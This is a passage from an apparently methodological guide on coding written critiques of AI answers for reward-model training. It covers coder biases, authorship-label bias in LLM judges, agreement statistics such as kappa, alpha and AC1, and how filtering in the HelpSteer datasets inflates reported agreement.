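People used both labels least often when they saw them on one screen. Kern and colleagues suspect this layout is the most common because it takes the fewest clicks. Nobody knows the right number of labels for these tweets, so the higher figures from the other layouts may include more false alarms. But if a single screen makes coders stop after the first fault they notice, an answer with three faults will get the same reward as an answer with one.

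The layout also affected models trained on the labels. Kern and colleagues trained a small language model on each set of labels and compared the models' predictions using Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure on which 1 is perfect agreement. For offensive language, alpha was 0.86 to 0.90 among the four models trained on separate-screen labels, but 0.68 to 0.75 between those models and the one trained on one-screen labels. There was no such split for hate speech. A reward model could also learn biases introduced by the layout of the coding form.

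### Order and drift

The table also shows an order effect. In the two layouts where people went through all the tweets twice, each label was more common when it came first. Hate speech fell from 33.5% to 31.8% when it came second, and offensive language from 59.0% to 54.4%. Kern and colleagues suggest that people were tired by the second round. When the questions alternated tweet by tweet, order made a small difference for hate speech and none for offensive language.

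Fatigue is one cause of drift, a gradual change in how a coder applies the codes. Coders may also become more lenient as they get used to bad answers, or forget the exceptions in the codebook. A mild complaint can look trivial right after a furious one. Drift is especially misleading if critiques arrive in batches. If coders work through critiques of an old model before those of a new one, and assign fewer fault codes as they tire, the new model will seem like an improvement.

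Shuffling the critiques separately for each coder spreads the effect of drift evenly over the old and new models, though it doesn't stop the drift. The order of the questions should vary as well. To detect drift, a project can give coders some critiques twice, near the beginning and near the end, far enough apart that they are unlikely to remember their first answers. If a coder found "possible harm" in 12 of these critiques the first time and 7 the second, the project should check the batches in between.

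### Visible scores and suggested codes

Many critiques come with a score, which can bias coders through anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure or answer one sees. A coder who sees a 2 out of 5 next to the dosage critique may look for enough faults to justify it, while a coder who sees a 4 may treat the same complaints as minor. The codes then partly repeat the score, and a formula that combines the two counts the same judgment twice. The codes will also predict the score well, and people can easily mistake this for evidence that the coding is good.

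The remedy is to hide the score from the coder. In the sunscreen study, the models that coded the women's reasons didn't see the women's product ratings, rankings or final choices. Pandey and Jajoo didn't run a version with the ratings visible, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Hiding the score also isn't enough if the comment repeats it, as the scripted openings in HelpSteer3 do.

Suggested codes can also anchor the people who review them. To save time, projects often have a language model fill in the codes and ask people to correct them. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) studied this practice with a framework from survey research, where a second coder sometimes checks the first one's work. The framework predicts that checkers will save effort by accepting the codes they are given, especially when they trust the source.

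In the experiment, 2,784 participants each checked ten greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. They believed that an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had planted the errors. Participants caught 82% of mistyped numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to apply the definitions shown on the screen. People checking suggested codes for critiques may therefore miss many mistakes, because a wrong suggestion is usually a matter of definition, such as "factual error" for a missing source.

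Half the participants had to type in the right number whenever they marked one as wrong. They rejected fewer numbers and missed more errors than the other half, but they also made fewer needless changes, and their accuracy was about the same (68%, against 66% without the requirement). A bonus for the most accurate 10% made little difference, as did the quality of the first three suggestions. Attitudes to AI mattered more, with skeptical people catching more errors than people who liked it.

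The experiment shows that human review leaves many errors in place, but not whether people would have done better without suggestions, because every participant saw one. A reward based on the reviewed codes would then reflect the suggesting model's biases, such as any tendency to code every request as a fault. Beck and colleagues also warn that agreement is a poor check on such data, because coders who accept the same wrong suggestion agree with each other. A better check is to have people code a random sample without suggestions and compare the results.

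### Rare codes and polite complaints

Coders may overlook a code they rarely use, because they stop looking for it or forget its definition. Suppose 100 of 10,000 critiques say that an answer is dangerous, and the coders miss half of them. They still apply this code correctly 99.5% of the time, but 50 dangerous answers go unpenalized. Rare codes are often the serious ones, so this error favors a policy that is usually pleasant and occasionally harmful.

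Overall accuracy can hide frequent errors on a single code, so each code needs its own check. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, had a language model sort reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 categories. When the model chose "government attack on civilians", it was right 85% of the time, but it found only 46% of the reports that belonged there. Tai and Li sampled the categories evenly where they could, so rarity in the sample probably doesn't explain the misses. When a code is rare, a random sample may contain too few cases to reveal such misses. To get enough cases, researchers can search for likely ones by keyword or mix in critiques they already know deserve the code.

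Giving a rare code its own pass may also help. In the tweet experiment, the share of the less common label, hate speech, rose by a quarter, from 26.8% on the shared screen to 33.5% when people looked for it first in a separate pass. Offensive language rose by about a seventh in the equivalent comparison. Hate speech was not rare in this experiment, though, and some of the extra labels may be wrong.

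Politeness can hide a complaint. One annotator might write, "The dose is wrong," and another, "Lovely answer! You might just want to double-check the dose." Both question the dose, but a coder could record the second comment as praise with a minor suggestion. The policy would then get a higher reward for the same mistake when the annotator was polite. Norms of politeness differ between cultures, so complaints from whole groups could count for less.

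The codebook can counter this by pairing blunt and polite versions of the same complaint under the same code. Researchers can also test coders by rewriting some blunt critiques politely and checking whether the codes change. The test needs care because softer wording sometimes expresses real doubt. "You might want to double-check" can mean that the annotator isn't sure, and the codebook should have a way to record that.

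### When a label's name overrides its definition

Language models don't get tired, and a developer can submit each critique in a fresh request so that earlier critiques don't influence how the model codes it. But models have other weaknesses as coders. For example, a model may rely on a label's usual meaning instead of the codebook's definition.

*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this by shuffling the definitions in three political codebooks. If the definition of a rally appeared under the label "march", for example, a model that followed the codebook would label a rally "march". The table shows how often Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, did so.

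| Texts | Followed the new definition | Kept the original label | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| News reports of protests | 10.8% | 55.8% | 33.5% |
| Reports of political violence | 12.9% | 20.9% | 66.2% |
| Sentences from party platforms | 3.2% | 30.3% | 66.5% |

Llama-3.3-70B, a model ten times larger, did somewhat better on the protest reports in a smaller test, following the new definition 24.5% of the time and keeping the original label 57% of the time. Training two small models on human-coded examples made them more accurate under the normal codebook, but also more likely to keep the original labels when definitions changed. Both results come from models much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

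The test is also harsher than ordinary coding, since no one would write a sensible codebook that defined a rally as a march. Definitions do have some effect. In earlier work by Andrew Halterman and Katherine Keith, cited by He and colleagues, giving models the codebook's text as well as the label names materially changed the validity of the results. In the study by Mishra and colleagues, adding the normal definitions raised Mistral's F1 on political violence from 0.449 to 0.548, but made almost no difference for protests, where the label names are already informative.

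Coders are most likely to misapply a codebook for critiques where it gives a common word a special meaning. Suppose "clarity" covers only the wording of an answer, and complaints about layout have their own code. A model that uses the everyday meaning will code both kinds of complaint as "clarity", and the policy may learn to simplify its sentences when people wanted a table. Changing the codebook's definition may have little effect on the codes the model assigns, because the model isn't using that definition.

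Changing the examples works better. When Mishra and colleagues gave Mistral the shuffled definitions along with similar texts that kept their original labels, F1 under the new scheme was only about 0.02. It rose to between 0.49 and 0.70 when they relabeled the same examples to match the new definitions. So a team that revises a definition should also recode its examples. Tai and Li test how much a model depends on label names by replacing them with meaningless ones such as "L001" and comparing the results.

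Sometimes the definition itself is inadequate. Tai and Li discuss a codebook for statements in which politicians claim credit for the results of European summits. Coders who had trained together over several rounds reached an alpha of 0.78, but independent coders using only the published codebook reached about 0.43. The first group had probably settled many cases in discussion without writing the answers down. A language model given only the codebook is in the same position as the second group.

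### Irrelevant words in the prompt

Words unrelated to the question can also change the codes a model assigns. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), researchers asked language models to assess business models and added one sentence to the prompt, such as "Peter Thiel backs this model". Compared with an endorsement from an unknown person, endorsements from famous people shifted the results by 12 to 13 percentage points in favor of the endorsed option.

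The direction of the effect can depend on the criterion. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), researchers varied the displayed source of research proposals. The label raised the models' scores for novelty and excitement but lowered those for feasibility, so averaging the three could hide most of the bias.

When a model codes critiques, details such as the annotator's job title or the name of the model that wrote the answer can bias it. It may grade a dosage error as more serious if "senior physician" appears above the critique than if "student" does. The reward would then give physicians' complaints more weight, though no one decided that it should. Developers can remove details the coder doesn't need. They can also code a sample with several wordings of the prompt and distrust any code that changes with the wording.

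### The human-authorship halo

Bias can also enter before coding, when the judge writes the reasons. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, studied this with Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 French book that retells one trivial incident in 99 styles. They took 30 of the exercises in English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Judges picked the version that better matched the style. Some saw no author labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels.

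Human and machine judges both favored text labeled as human-written. The 556 human judges chose GPT-4's version 47.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 61.5% when they were swapped, a difference of 13.7 points. The 13 language models chose it 29.8% and 64.1% of the time, a difference of 34.3 points. Without labels, the models chose it 49.4% of the time. The bias persisted when the researchers changed the labels to "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human". In a second study, 14 models judged texts written by all 14, and the difference was 25.8 points.

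The people only made a choice, but the models also gave brief reasons. Haverals and Martin therefore had 5,846 pairs of explanations in which the same model discussed the same two texts, once with correct labels and once with swapped ones. They read several hundred explanations and wrote a codebook with six criteria. For each criterion an explanation mentioned, coders recorded whether it counted for or against each text and quoted the words that showed this. The coders didn't see the authorship labels and were told not to check whether the claims were true.

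Two researchers coded 98 pairs. Three language models from two companies then coded all of them, and a code counted if at least two models assigned it. The first column of figures shows how often an argument switched to favor the other text when the labels changed. The kappas measure agreement on whether a criterion was present. Precision is the share of the models' codes that both human coders also assigned.

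| Criterion | Switched sides | Kappa, people | Kappa, models | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a formal rule | 30.1% | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Word choice and sound | about 30% | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Natural voice | about 25% | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Clarity | 9.0% | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Novelty | 13.1% | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| Fits the genre | about 30% | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

When the authorship labels were swapped, the models changed their choice in 32.5% of pairs. Depending on the criterion, 85% to 97% of these changes favored the text labeled as human-written. At least one argument switched sides in 96% of the pairs where the choice changed, and in about 1% of the rest. In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4 praised invented words such as "astrohelicoptering" in Queneau's science fiction version when that text was labeled as human-written, but called them excessive when the labels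 were swapped.

The reasons came after the choice, as in the sunscreen study, so that close match is less surprising than it looks. Good coding can't correct the reasons, whether or not they caused the choice. A coder who accurately records "word choice +1" passes the judge's bias on to the reward.

Author labels swayed the models even when the text broke a rule that anyone could check. One exercise bans the letter *e*, and GPT-4's version contained nine of them. The models chose that version in 11 of 38 runs when it was labeled correctly, but in 23 of 36 when it was labeled as human-written. People chose it less often under the false label, in 6 of 33 cases compared with 12 of 31, though these groups are small.

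In most preference data, both responses come from language models, so a general prejudice against AI writing should largely cancel out. But when a project compares model answers with human ones, the reward would favor the human answers because they are labeled as human, unless the project hides who wrote each answer.

Haverals and Martin also found that when coders agreed a criterion was present, they nearly always agreed on whether it was used as praise or criticism, with weighted kappas of 0.88 or more. This agreement may not carry over to human critiques. The critiques in the study were written by models to justify a choice between two texts, a task that encourages explicit judgments, while an annotator who is trying to be polite may be less explicit.

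### Errors that several coders share

When several models used as coders agree with each other more than people do, that doesn't show that the models are more accurate. In the row for "natural voice", for example, the models agreed with each other more than the two people did. But when most of the models found an argument about naturalness, both people had found one only 38% of the time. Requiring both people to have found it is a strict standard, since one may have seen an argument that the other missed.

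Coders who make the same errors can agree more often but produce a less accurate majority vote. Suppose three coders each get 20% of yes-or-no decisions wrong. If their errors are independent, any two of them agree 68% of the time, and the majority vote is wrong 10.4% of the time. If they all make the same errors, they agree 100% of the time, but the vote is wrong 20% of the time. Voting does not reduce the shared error, so it carries over into the reward, and it cannot be detected from the agreement rate.

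People and models can also share errors if the codebook is incomplete. Halterman and Keith simulated this in *What is a protest anyway?* (2025). The full definition of a protest excludes violent events, but the coders get a version without that exclusion, so the human coders count violent events as protests. The model does too, apart from some random errors. Checking the model against the human codes can't expose the mistake, because the human codes contain it. The simulation assumes this outcome, so it shows how the problem works but not how common it is.

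Using models from different companies makes identical errors less likely, but it doesn't help if the codebook causes the errors. Tai and Li found that some confusions between categories recurred in two models from different developers, while others appeared in only one. They treat a recurring confusion as a reason to read the texts. For each major error pattern, a reviewer looks at five to ten cases and decides whether the model broke a clear rule, the codebook was unclear, the human code was wrong, or the case needs a decision that the codebook's concept doesn't settle. Tai and Li rewrite a codebook entry only if the same fault in its wording explains most of the cases. When they tried this on two published codebooks, the revisions to both reduced the targeted errors on texts they had set aside.

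## How agreement between coders is calculated

Agreement statistics measure how much the codes depend on who assigned them, but they don't detect errors that coders share. If one coder finds a safety concern in a critique and another doesn't, the reward depends on which of them read it. Researchers have two or more coders code the same critiques independently, then compare the results. They can use several formulas for the comparison, and for the same set of codes one formula can give 0.31 and another 0.96.

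### The main formulas

Suppose two coders read 100 critiques and decide whether each one deserves the code "safety concern".

| | Coder B: safety concern | Coder B: no safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: safety concern** | 1 | 2 |
| **Coder A: no safety concern** | 2 | 95 |

Percent agreement is the share of critiques that both coders treated the same way, here (1 + 95) / 100 = 96%. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures for language data, James (2026) considers it a useful baseline but warns that it can overstate reliability when some categories are much more common than others. Most critiques here were left unmarked, so the coders would have agreed about 94% of the time even if each had marked three at random without reading them.

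Cohen's kappa, from 1960, measures agreement beyond that level:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Kappa is (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), where Po is the observed agreement, here 0.96, and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. Each coder used the code for 3% of the critiques, so by chance both would use it 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009 of the time and both would leave it off 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.9409 of the time. Pe is the sum, 0.9418, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.9418) / (1 − 0.9418) = 0.31. A negative kappa means the coders agreed less often than expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more coders.

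Weighted kappa is for codes with a natural order, such as the severity grades "minor", "serious" and "dangerous". It counts some disagreements as worse than others:

κw = 1 − Σ wij oij / Σ wij eij

Here oij is the share of critiques to which coder A gave grade *i* and coder B gave grade *j*, eij is the share expected by chance, and wij is the penalty for that combination. Linear penalties are proportional to the distance between the grades, and quadratic penalties to the square of that distance. The penalty for confusing "minor" with "dangerous" is therefore twice the penalty for confusing "minor" with "serious" if penalties are linear, and four times if they are quadratic.

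Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Do / De

The observed disagreement, Do, is 0.04. The expected disagreement, De, is the probability that two decisions drawn at random without replacement from all 200 will differ. With 6 "yes" and 194 "no" decisions, that is 2 × 6 × 194 / (200 × 199) = 0.0585, so alpha is 1 − 0.04 / 0.0585 = 0.32. The formula also works for more than two coders, incomplete data and other definitions of a difference, which makes alpha convenient for large feedback projects, where the same people rarely code everything. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021) starts with yes-or-no decisions by two observers and works up to measurements of any kind with missing data.

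Alpha and kappa are only approximately equivalent for two coders with complete, unordered data, though James describes them as equivalent. Kappa uses each coder's own rate of assigning a code, while alpha pools the rates. Suppose a strict coder marks 25 critiques out of 100, and a lenient coder marks only 5 of those 25. Kappa is 0.27 and alpha is 0.22. Kappa is higher because using separate rates gives a lower estimate of chance agreement, so the same observed agreement gets a higher score. For training, a difference in strictness is as much a fault as any other disagreement, which is a small argument for alpha.

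Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement. *Labeling Free-text Data using Language Model Ensembles* (2025) gives the version for any number of coders and categories:

Pe = Σ pk (1 − pk) / (q − 1)

There are *q* categories, and pk is the overall share of decisions in category *k*. For a yes-or-no code, the chance agreement used in AC1 is 2p(1 − p), or 2 × 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.0582. AC1 is then (0.96 − 0.0582) / (1 − 0.0582) = 0.96.

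Suppose the coders also apply a more common code, "factual error". They both mark it on 48 critiques, both leave it off another 48, and disagree on 4, with each coder marking 2 that the other does not.

| Measure | Data it suits | "Safety concern" | "Factual error" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Any codes, as a baseline | 96% | 96% |
| Cohen's kappa | Two coders, unordered codes | 0.31 | 0.92 |
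| Weighted kappa | Two coders, ordered grades | same as kappa | same as kappa |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of coders, any kind of code, missing data | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more coders, unordered codes, one category much more common | 0.96 | 0.92 |

### The problem with rare codes

The coders disagreed on four critiques for each code, but kappa is three times as high for "factual error". Random marking would produce about 50 disagreements for "factual error", which is common, and about 6 for the rare code, so 4 disagreements is much better than chance for the first and only slightly better for the second. Statisticians call this effect the prevalence problem, or the kappa paradox.

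Statisticians disagree about whether it is a defect that kappa can be low when the cases are nearly all alike. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) outlines the dispute. Kilem Gwet, who devised the alternative measure AC1, objects that kappa's estimate of chance agreement uses all the ratings, as if the coders had assigned every one at random. Helena Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is hard to reach with any measure when the cases are so similar. On their view, a low kappa correctly indicates that the sample offered little opportunity to test the coders.

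Gwet's objection is reasonable, since coders who read 95 harmless critiques and leave the code off are presumably not guessing. But AC1 has a serious weakness. As *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) points out, it can be positive even if the coders' decisions are independent of each other. In the safety example, two coders who each marked 3% of critiques at random would get an AC1 of about 0.94, barely below the real coders' 0.96.

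Kappa is also hard to trust here because it depends on very few critiques. If coder B had also marked one of the two critiques that only coder A marked, kappa would be 0.56 instead of 0.31. If coder B had missed the one critique that both marked, kappa would be −0.02.

Percent agreement estimates how often a second coder would have made the same entry. Kappa and alpha compare the coders with people who use the code equally often but at random, while AC1 uses a level of chance agreement that falls as a code becomes rarer. A developer who plans to penalize dangerous answers needs to know how likely one coder is to report a safety concern when the other does. Positive agreement estimates this as twice the number of joint marks divided by the total number of marks, or 2 × 1 / (3 + 3) = 0.33. The equivalent figure for leaving the code off is 0.98. So when one coder leaves the code off, the other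 nearly always does too, but a penalty for a dangerous answer would usually depend on which coder read the critique.

In *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023), Unterbusch, Sadeghi and colleagues had two coders each read 485 reviews to find those in which users ask for something to be explained. Both coders found such a request in 13 reviews, they disagreed about 24, and neither found one in 448. Agreement was 95%, kappa 0.495 and AC1 0.945. Unterbusch and colleagues considered the kappa paradoxically low and concluded from the AC1 that agreement was nearly perfect. But the positive agreement calculated from their counts is only 0.52. For a project about finding these requests, the lower level of agreement indicated by kappa seems closer to the truth.

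Kappa can be 0 when the coders agree on almost everything. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media comments about harm from AI, pairs of annotators checked whether the steps of an automated analysis had worked. In some samples one annotator gave the same verdict every time, and kappa was 0.000. If one coder answers "correct" every time and the other does so 95% of the time, observed and expected agreement are both 95%, so kappa is 0. The researchers relied on the high AC1 and percent agreement instead. Those figures indicate that the annotators found few mistakes, but a sample like this contains no evidence that the annotator who always gave the same verdict would recognize one.

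For rare codes, the table of counts is the most useful thing to publish, because readers can calculate any of these measures from it. If researchers add critiques by searching for likely cases, they should report agreement on those critiques separately, because kappa tends to rise as a code becomes more common in the sample.

### Several codes per critique

The dosage critique needs several codes. Suppose coder A assigns clarity, brevity, factual error and missing source, while coder B assigns clarity, factual error and possible harm. They agree on two codes and differ on three. How similar the two sets of codes are depends on the measure used.

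| Measure | How it works | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 if the sets are identical, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Hamming, with 20 codes in the codebook | Share of all codes treated the same way | 17/20 = 0.85 |
| Jaccard | Shared codes divided by all codes that either coder used | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| MASI | Jaccard, reduced if the sets aren't identical | 0.40 × 1/3 = 0.13 |

MASI stands for "measuring agreement on set-valued items". It multiplies the Jaccard figure by 2/3 if one coder applied all of the other's codes and more, and by 1/3 if each coder applied a code that the other didn't. The first reduction is smaller on the reasoning that a coder who stopped early disagrees less with a colleague than one who read the critique differently.

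The Hamming figure is high because the 15 codes that neither coder used count as agreements. In an example from Menzner and Leidner, three people labeled sentences from news articles with 31 types of bias. For one sentence, the first person chose two types and the second chose three others, yet their Hamming agreement was 26/31, or 84%. Adding irrelevant codes to the codebook would raise it further.

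Joint omissions can be meaningful, though. Menzner and Leidner compare the task to an aircraft inspection, where most boxes on a checklist of defects should stay empty and the empty boxes matter. Similarly, if both coders considered the code "possible harm" and neither applied it, their joint omission is informative. With a long codebook, they may not have considered it, and then the omission is weak evidence of agreement.

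None of these similarities corrects for chance, but researchers can correct for it by using 1 minus the similarity as the distance in alpha. Do is then the average distance between two coders' sets for the same critique, and De is the average distance between sets paired at random. The choice of distance affects the result. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted the reasons annotators disagreed about responses into ten categories, with more than one allowed per example. Three of the researchers coded 50 new examples from each of two preference datasets. Kappa, which required identical sets, was 0.59 for one dataset and 0.58 for the other. For the same coding, alpha with the MASI distance, which counts partial matches as partial agreement, was 0.68 and 0.62.

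The standard MASI distance ignores meaning, so missing "brevity" counts as much as missing "possible harm". Projects can design their own distance instead. For signed codes, it would make sense to treat "clarity +1" against "clarity −1" as a worse disagreement than "clarity +1" against no code. But Artstein and Poesio caution in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that while such weighted measures suit many tasks better, their values are harder to interpret. A MASI-based alpha of 0.68 has no obvious equivalent on the familiar kappa scale.

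An overall figure can also hide poor agreement on one code. Menzner and Leidner prove that when chance agreement comes from the pooled rates, the overall figure based on Hamming agreement is an average of the figures for individual codes, weighted by 2p(1 − p). The weight is largest for codes that apply to half the critiques and shrinks toward zero for rare ones. In the example above, "factual error" has a weight of 0.5 and "safety concern" has a weight of 0.058. A codebook with just these two codes would have an overall figure of (0.5 × 0.92 + 0.058 × 0.31) / 0.558 = 0.86, so it would look reliable despite the coders' poor agreement on "safety concern".

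### Coders who mark different passages

If coders also choose the coding units, they may agree that the dosage critique reports a factual error but mark different passages for it.

A common approach treats one coder's passages as predictions and the other's as the correct answers, then calculates F1, which equals 2 × matches / (passages marked by A + passages marked by B). If coder A marks four passages, coder B marks three, and two match exactly, F1 is 4/7, or 0.57. The formula is useful here because a text contains countless possible passages, and it doesn't require counting the ones that neither coder marked. But it doesn't correct for chance agreement, and the strict version treats a boundary that is off by one word as a complete miss.

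Other measures penalize near misses less. Boundary edit distance counts the changes needed to turn one coder's division of the text into the other's, and treats near misses as a separate kind of change. Mathet, Widlöcher and Métivier, in *The Unified and Holistic Method Gamma (γ) for Inter-Annotator Agreement Measure*, argue that matching up the passages and measuring agreement should be done together. Their gamma measure uses the pairing of passages that minimizes the overall differences in position and category, then compares those differences with what would be expected by chance.

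A single agreement figure for dividing comments into units and coding them doesn't show which step caused the disagreement. In *Validity and Transparency in Quantifying Open-Ended Data*, Conry-Murray, Waltzer and colleagues (2024) recommend testing agreement on the division separately whenever it requires judgment. For critiques, coders could first divide the comments independently, agree on a final division, and then code the same units. If they disagree mostly about the division, the codebook needs better rules for dividing comments, not better definitions of the codes.

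### Quadratic weights and reversed preferences

Reports on feedback datasets often give a weighted kappa for the annotators' ratings. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference used quadratic weights on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie.

These weights depend only on the distance between two ratings. If one annotator chooses −1 and another chooses 1, they disagree about which response is better, and the penalty is 2² = 4. The penalty is also 4 if they choose 1 and 3, although they then agree on which response is better and disagree only about how much better it is. Because the scale has no 0, software that numbers the six options by position would treat −1 and 1 as adjacent and give them a penalty of only 1.

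Weighted kappa can be the same whether or not annotators disagree about which response is better. Suppose two annotators each rate 100 pairs of responses, use −3, −1, 1 and 3 equally often, and give identical ratings to 80 pairs. In one version, the other 20 disagreements are all between −1 and 1. In a second version, they are all between 1 and 3 or between −1 and −3. Both versions have an average penalty of 0.8 and an expected penalty of 10, so weighted kappa is 0.92 in both. Yet the annotators pick opposite winners for 20% of the pairs in the first version and for none in the second, so a reward model trained only on the winner would get contradictory labels only in the first. Anyone training such a model would also want to know how often annotators chose the same winner.

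The prevalence problem affects weighted kappa too, because the expected penalty shrinks when most ratings are similar. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated individual responses for five qualities. After filtering, kappa was 0.428 for coherence and 0.793 for correctness. Coherence ratings averaged 3.64 out of 4, so they varied little, and the lower kappa doesn't necessarily mean that the annotators were worse at judging coherence.

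### How filtering raises agreement

Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference, which they describe as strong reliability and attribute to careful recruitment, quality control and the removal of outliers. They published only the kappa calculated after filtering. For each pair of responses, they kept the three ratings closest to each other out of three to five, and they dropped the pair if those three still differed by more than two points.

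If five people rate a pair −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2, the three closest ratings are 1, 2 and 2. Their average rounds to 2, so the dataset records that the second response is better. The average of all five ratings is 0.4, which rounds to 0, and the team leaves pairs with an overall rating of 0 out of reward-model training. The filter therefore turns a near-tie into a clear preference, and the kappa calculation leaves out the two people who preferred the first response. The ratings −3, −3, 3, 3 and 3 would become a unanimous 3. In a loss multiplied by the strength of the preference, like the one the team used for HelpSteer2, this pair would get the greatest possible weight even though the raters were sharply divided.

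A filter like this can produce perfect agreement even from random votes. Suppose five annotators each flip a coin to choose between responses A and B. At least three of them must choose the same response, so the filter can always keep three matching votes. If it does this for every pair, observed agreement is 100%. Across many pairs, A and B each win about half the time, so expected agreement is about 50%, and kappa rises from an expected value of 0 before filtering to (1 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 1.

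If three annotators chose among the six ratings on the real scale by rolling a die, their ratings would fall within two points of one another in 60 of the 216 possible outcomes. If we keep only those 60, the average squared difference between two annotators is 1.47, compared with 8.6 for ratings paired at random, and weighted kappa is 0.83. Removing the near-ties raises kappa to 0.86. With penalties based on position, kappa is 0.76 before the near-ties are removed and 0.77 after. Real annotators in the HelpSteer2 preferences reached 0.843 after the same filtering and 0.878 once near-ties were also removed.

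Those annotators were certainly not choosing at random. Their kappa before filtering was 0.489, far above the 0 expected from random ratings, and Wang and colleagues discarded only about 10% of the tasks for excessive disagreement, whereas random ratings would have led them to discard 72%. The kappa after filtering barely distinguishes the annotators' ratings from random ones. For HelpSteer3-Preference, the equivalent kappa before filtering is missing.

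Both filtering and clearer guidelines can raise agreement over the course of a project. In HelpSteer2, kappa for the helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 as the team clarified its guidelines, kept the three closest ratings and removed annotators who often disagreed with the rest. Discarding contested responses raised it to 0.791. By the end, the vendor and the researchers had excluded about half of all annotations. Clearer guidelines may have produced genuine agreement, but the published figures don't separate this effect from the effect of selection. The team also called in two more annotators when the first three disagreed strongly, so the filter had the most ratings to choose from where annotators were most divided.

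Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual ratings and measured agreement without the filter. They derived each annotator's preference from the difference between the two helpfulness scores, and found a weighted kappa of 0.389 for HelpSteer2 and 0.268 for MultiPref, another preference dataset. These figures better reflect how much people agree when several of them compare the same two answers.

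Developers have good reasons to filter training data, since some outliers come from people who misread the task. The other outliers could be errors or legitimate differences of opinion. Either way, the 0.890 figure is about people's preferences, not the coding of their written justifications.

### Thresholds and what to report

Researchers often compare their result with a threshold, but the published thresholds conflict. J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed the best-known scale in 1977, which labels 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Virginia Tech's *Path A — Inter-Rater Reliability*, a teaching guide, calls these bands explicitly arbitrary. Klaus Krippendorff's usual standard for alpha is 0.8, with 0.67 as the minimum for tentative conclusions. *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding* (Halpin, 2024) cites other guidelines that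 require 0.8 to 0.9, and one that requires 0.8 on 95% of the codes. Under that last rule, a codebook with 20 codes could pass even if agreement on one of them, such as "safety concern", fell below 0.8.

The same label also means different things for different measures. On Landis and Koch's scale, the coders in the safety example have "fair" agreement by kappa and "almost perfect" agreement by AC1. Conry-Murray and colleagues advise choosing the measure and the threshold before the test, and setting a higher threshold if bad coding could cause serious harm. A team could reasonably accept 0.6 for "brevity" but require a much higher value for "possible harm".

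Agreement needs to be calculated for each code, because an average doesn't show which definitions need fixing. In *Identifying Quality Indicators in Student Self-Reflections in Software Engineering* (Minish, Galster and Gilson, 2026), three people applied eight codes to 100 pieces of student writing. Alpha averaged 0.67 across the codes, which is Krippendorff's minimum, but it was 0.96 for "future intention" and only 0.33 for "perspective", which covers passages about other people's points of view. After the team discussed the disagreements, clarified the guidelines and coded another 100 texts, alpha for "perspective" rose to 0.68.

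Each figure also needs a confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the sample. By the standard approximation, the 95% interval for the kappa of 0.31 in the safety example runs from about −0.18, which is worse than chance, to 0.81, which is "almost perfect". For "factual error", with the same number of critiques and the same percent agreement, the interval runs from 0.84 to nearly 1. Narrowing the safety code's interval to 0.1 on either side would take roughly 2,500 double-coded critiques. The approximation is crude when so few critiques have the code, which is another reason to publish the counts.

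Coders should do the test independently, before they discuss its critiques. Otherwise the result measures how well they reached a compromise, and one coder may have given in to the other. *Move Fast and Mend Things* reports agreement from before the annotators settled their differences. Discussion can still improve the codebook, but the next test then needs critiques the coders haven't discussed.

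Even independent tests can mislead if researchers choose among the results. Conry-Murray and colleagues call this "kappa-hacking" and simulated several forms of it, with 5,000 repetitions each. In one simulation, six mediocre coders had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 as a group. In 52% of the repetitions, at least one pair of them reached 0.70, a common threshold, so a team could appear to pass by reporting only that pair. Merging two of three categories raised kappa from 0.65 to 0.71.

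Easy cases have a larger effect. When a quarter of the simulated items were blank responses, which anyone could code correctly, kappa for two mediocre coders rose from 0.37 to 0.55. Feedback data contains many empty comments and replies such as "ok". Researchers should remove these before the test, or report agreement without them, because coders who agree that an empty comment contains no complaint haven't shown that they can recognize a complaint.

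Conry-Murray and colleagues also examined how often researchers publish enough information for readers to judge their coding. They reviewed all 956 articles published in four leading psychology journals in 2020 and 2021, and found 200 in which people had coded open-ended material. Of these, 79% gave an agreement statistic, but only 36% provided a codebook, and 23% provided one with descriptions and examples for most categories. Without the codebook, a reader who sees a kappa of 0.85 for "safety" can't tell what the coders counted as a safety concern.

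## How codes become a single reward

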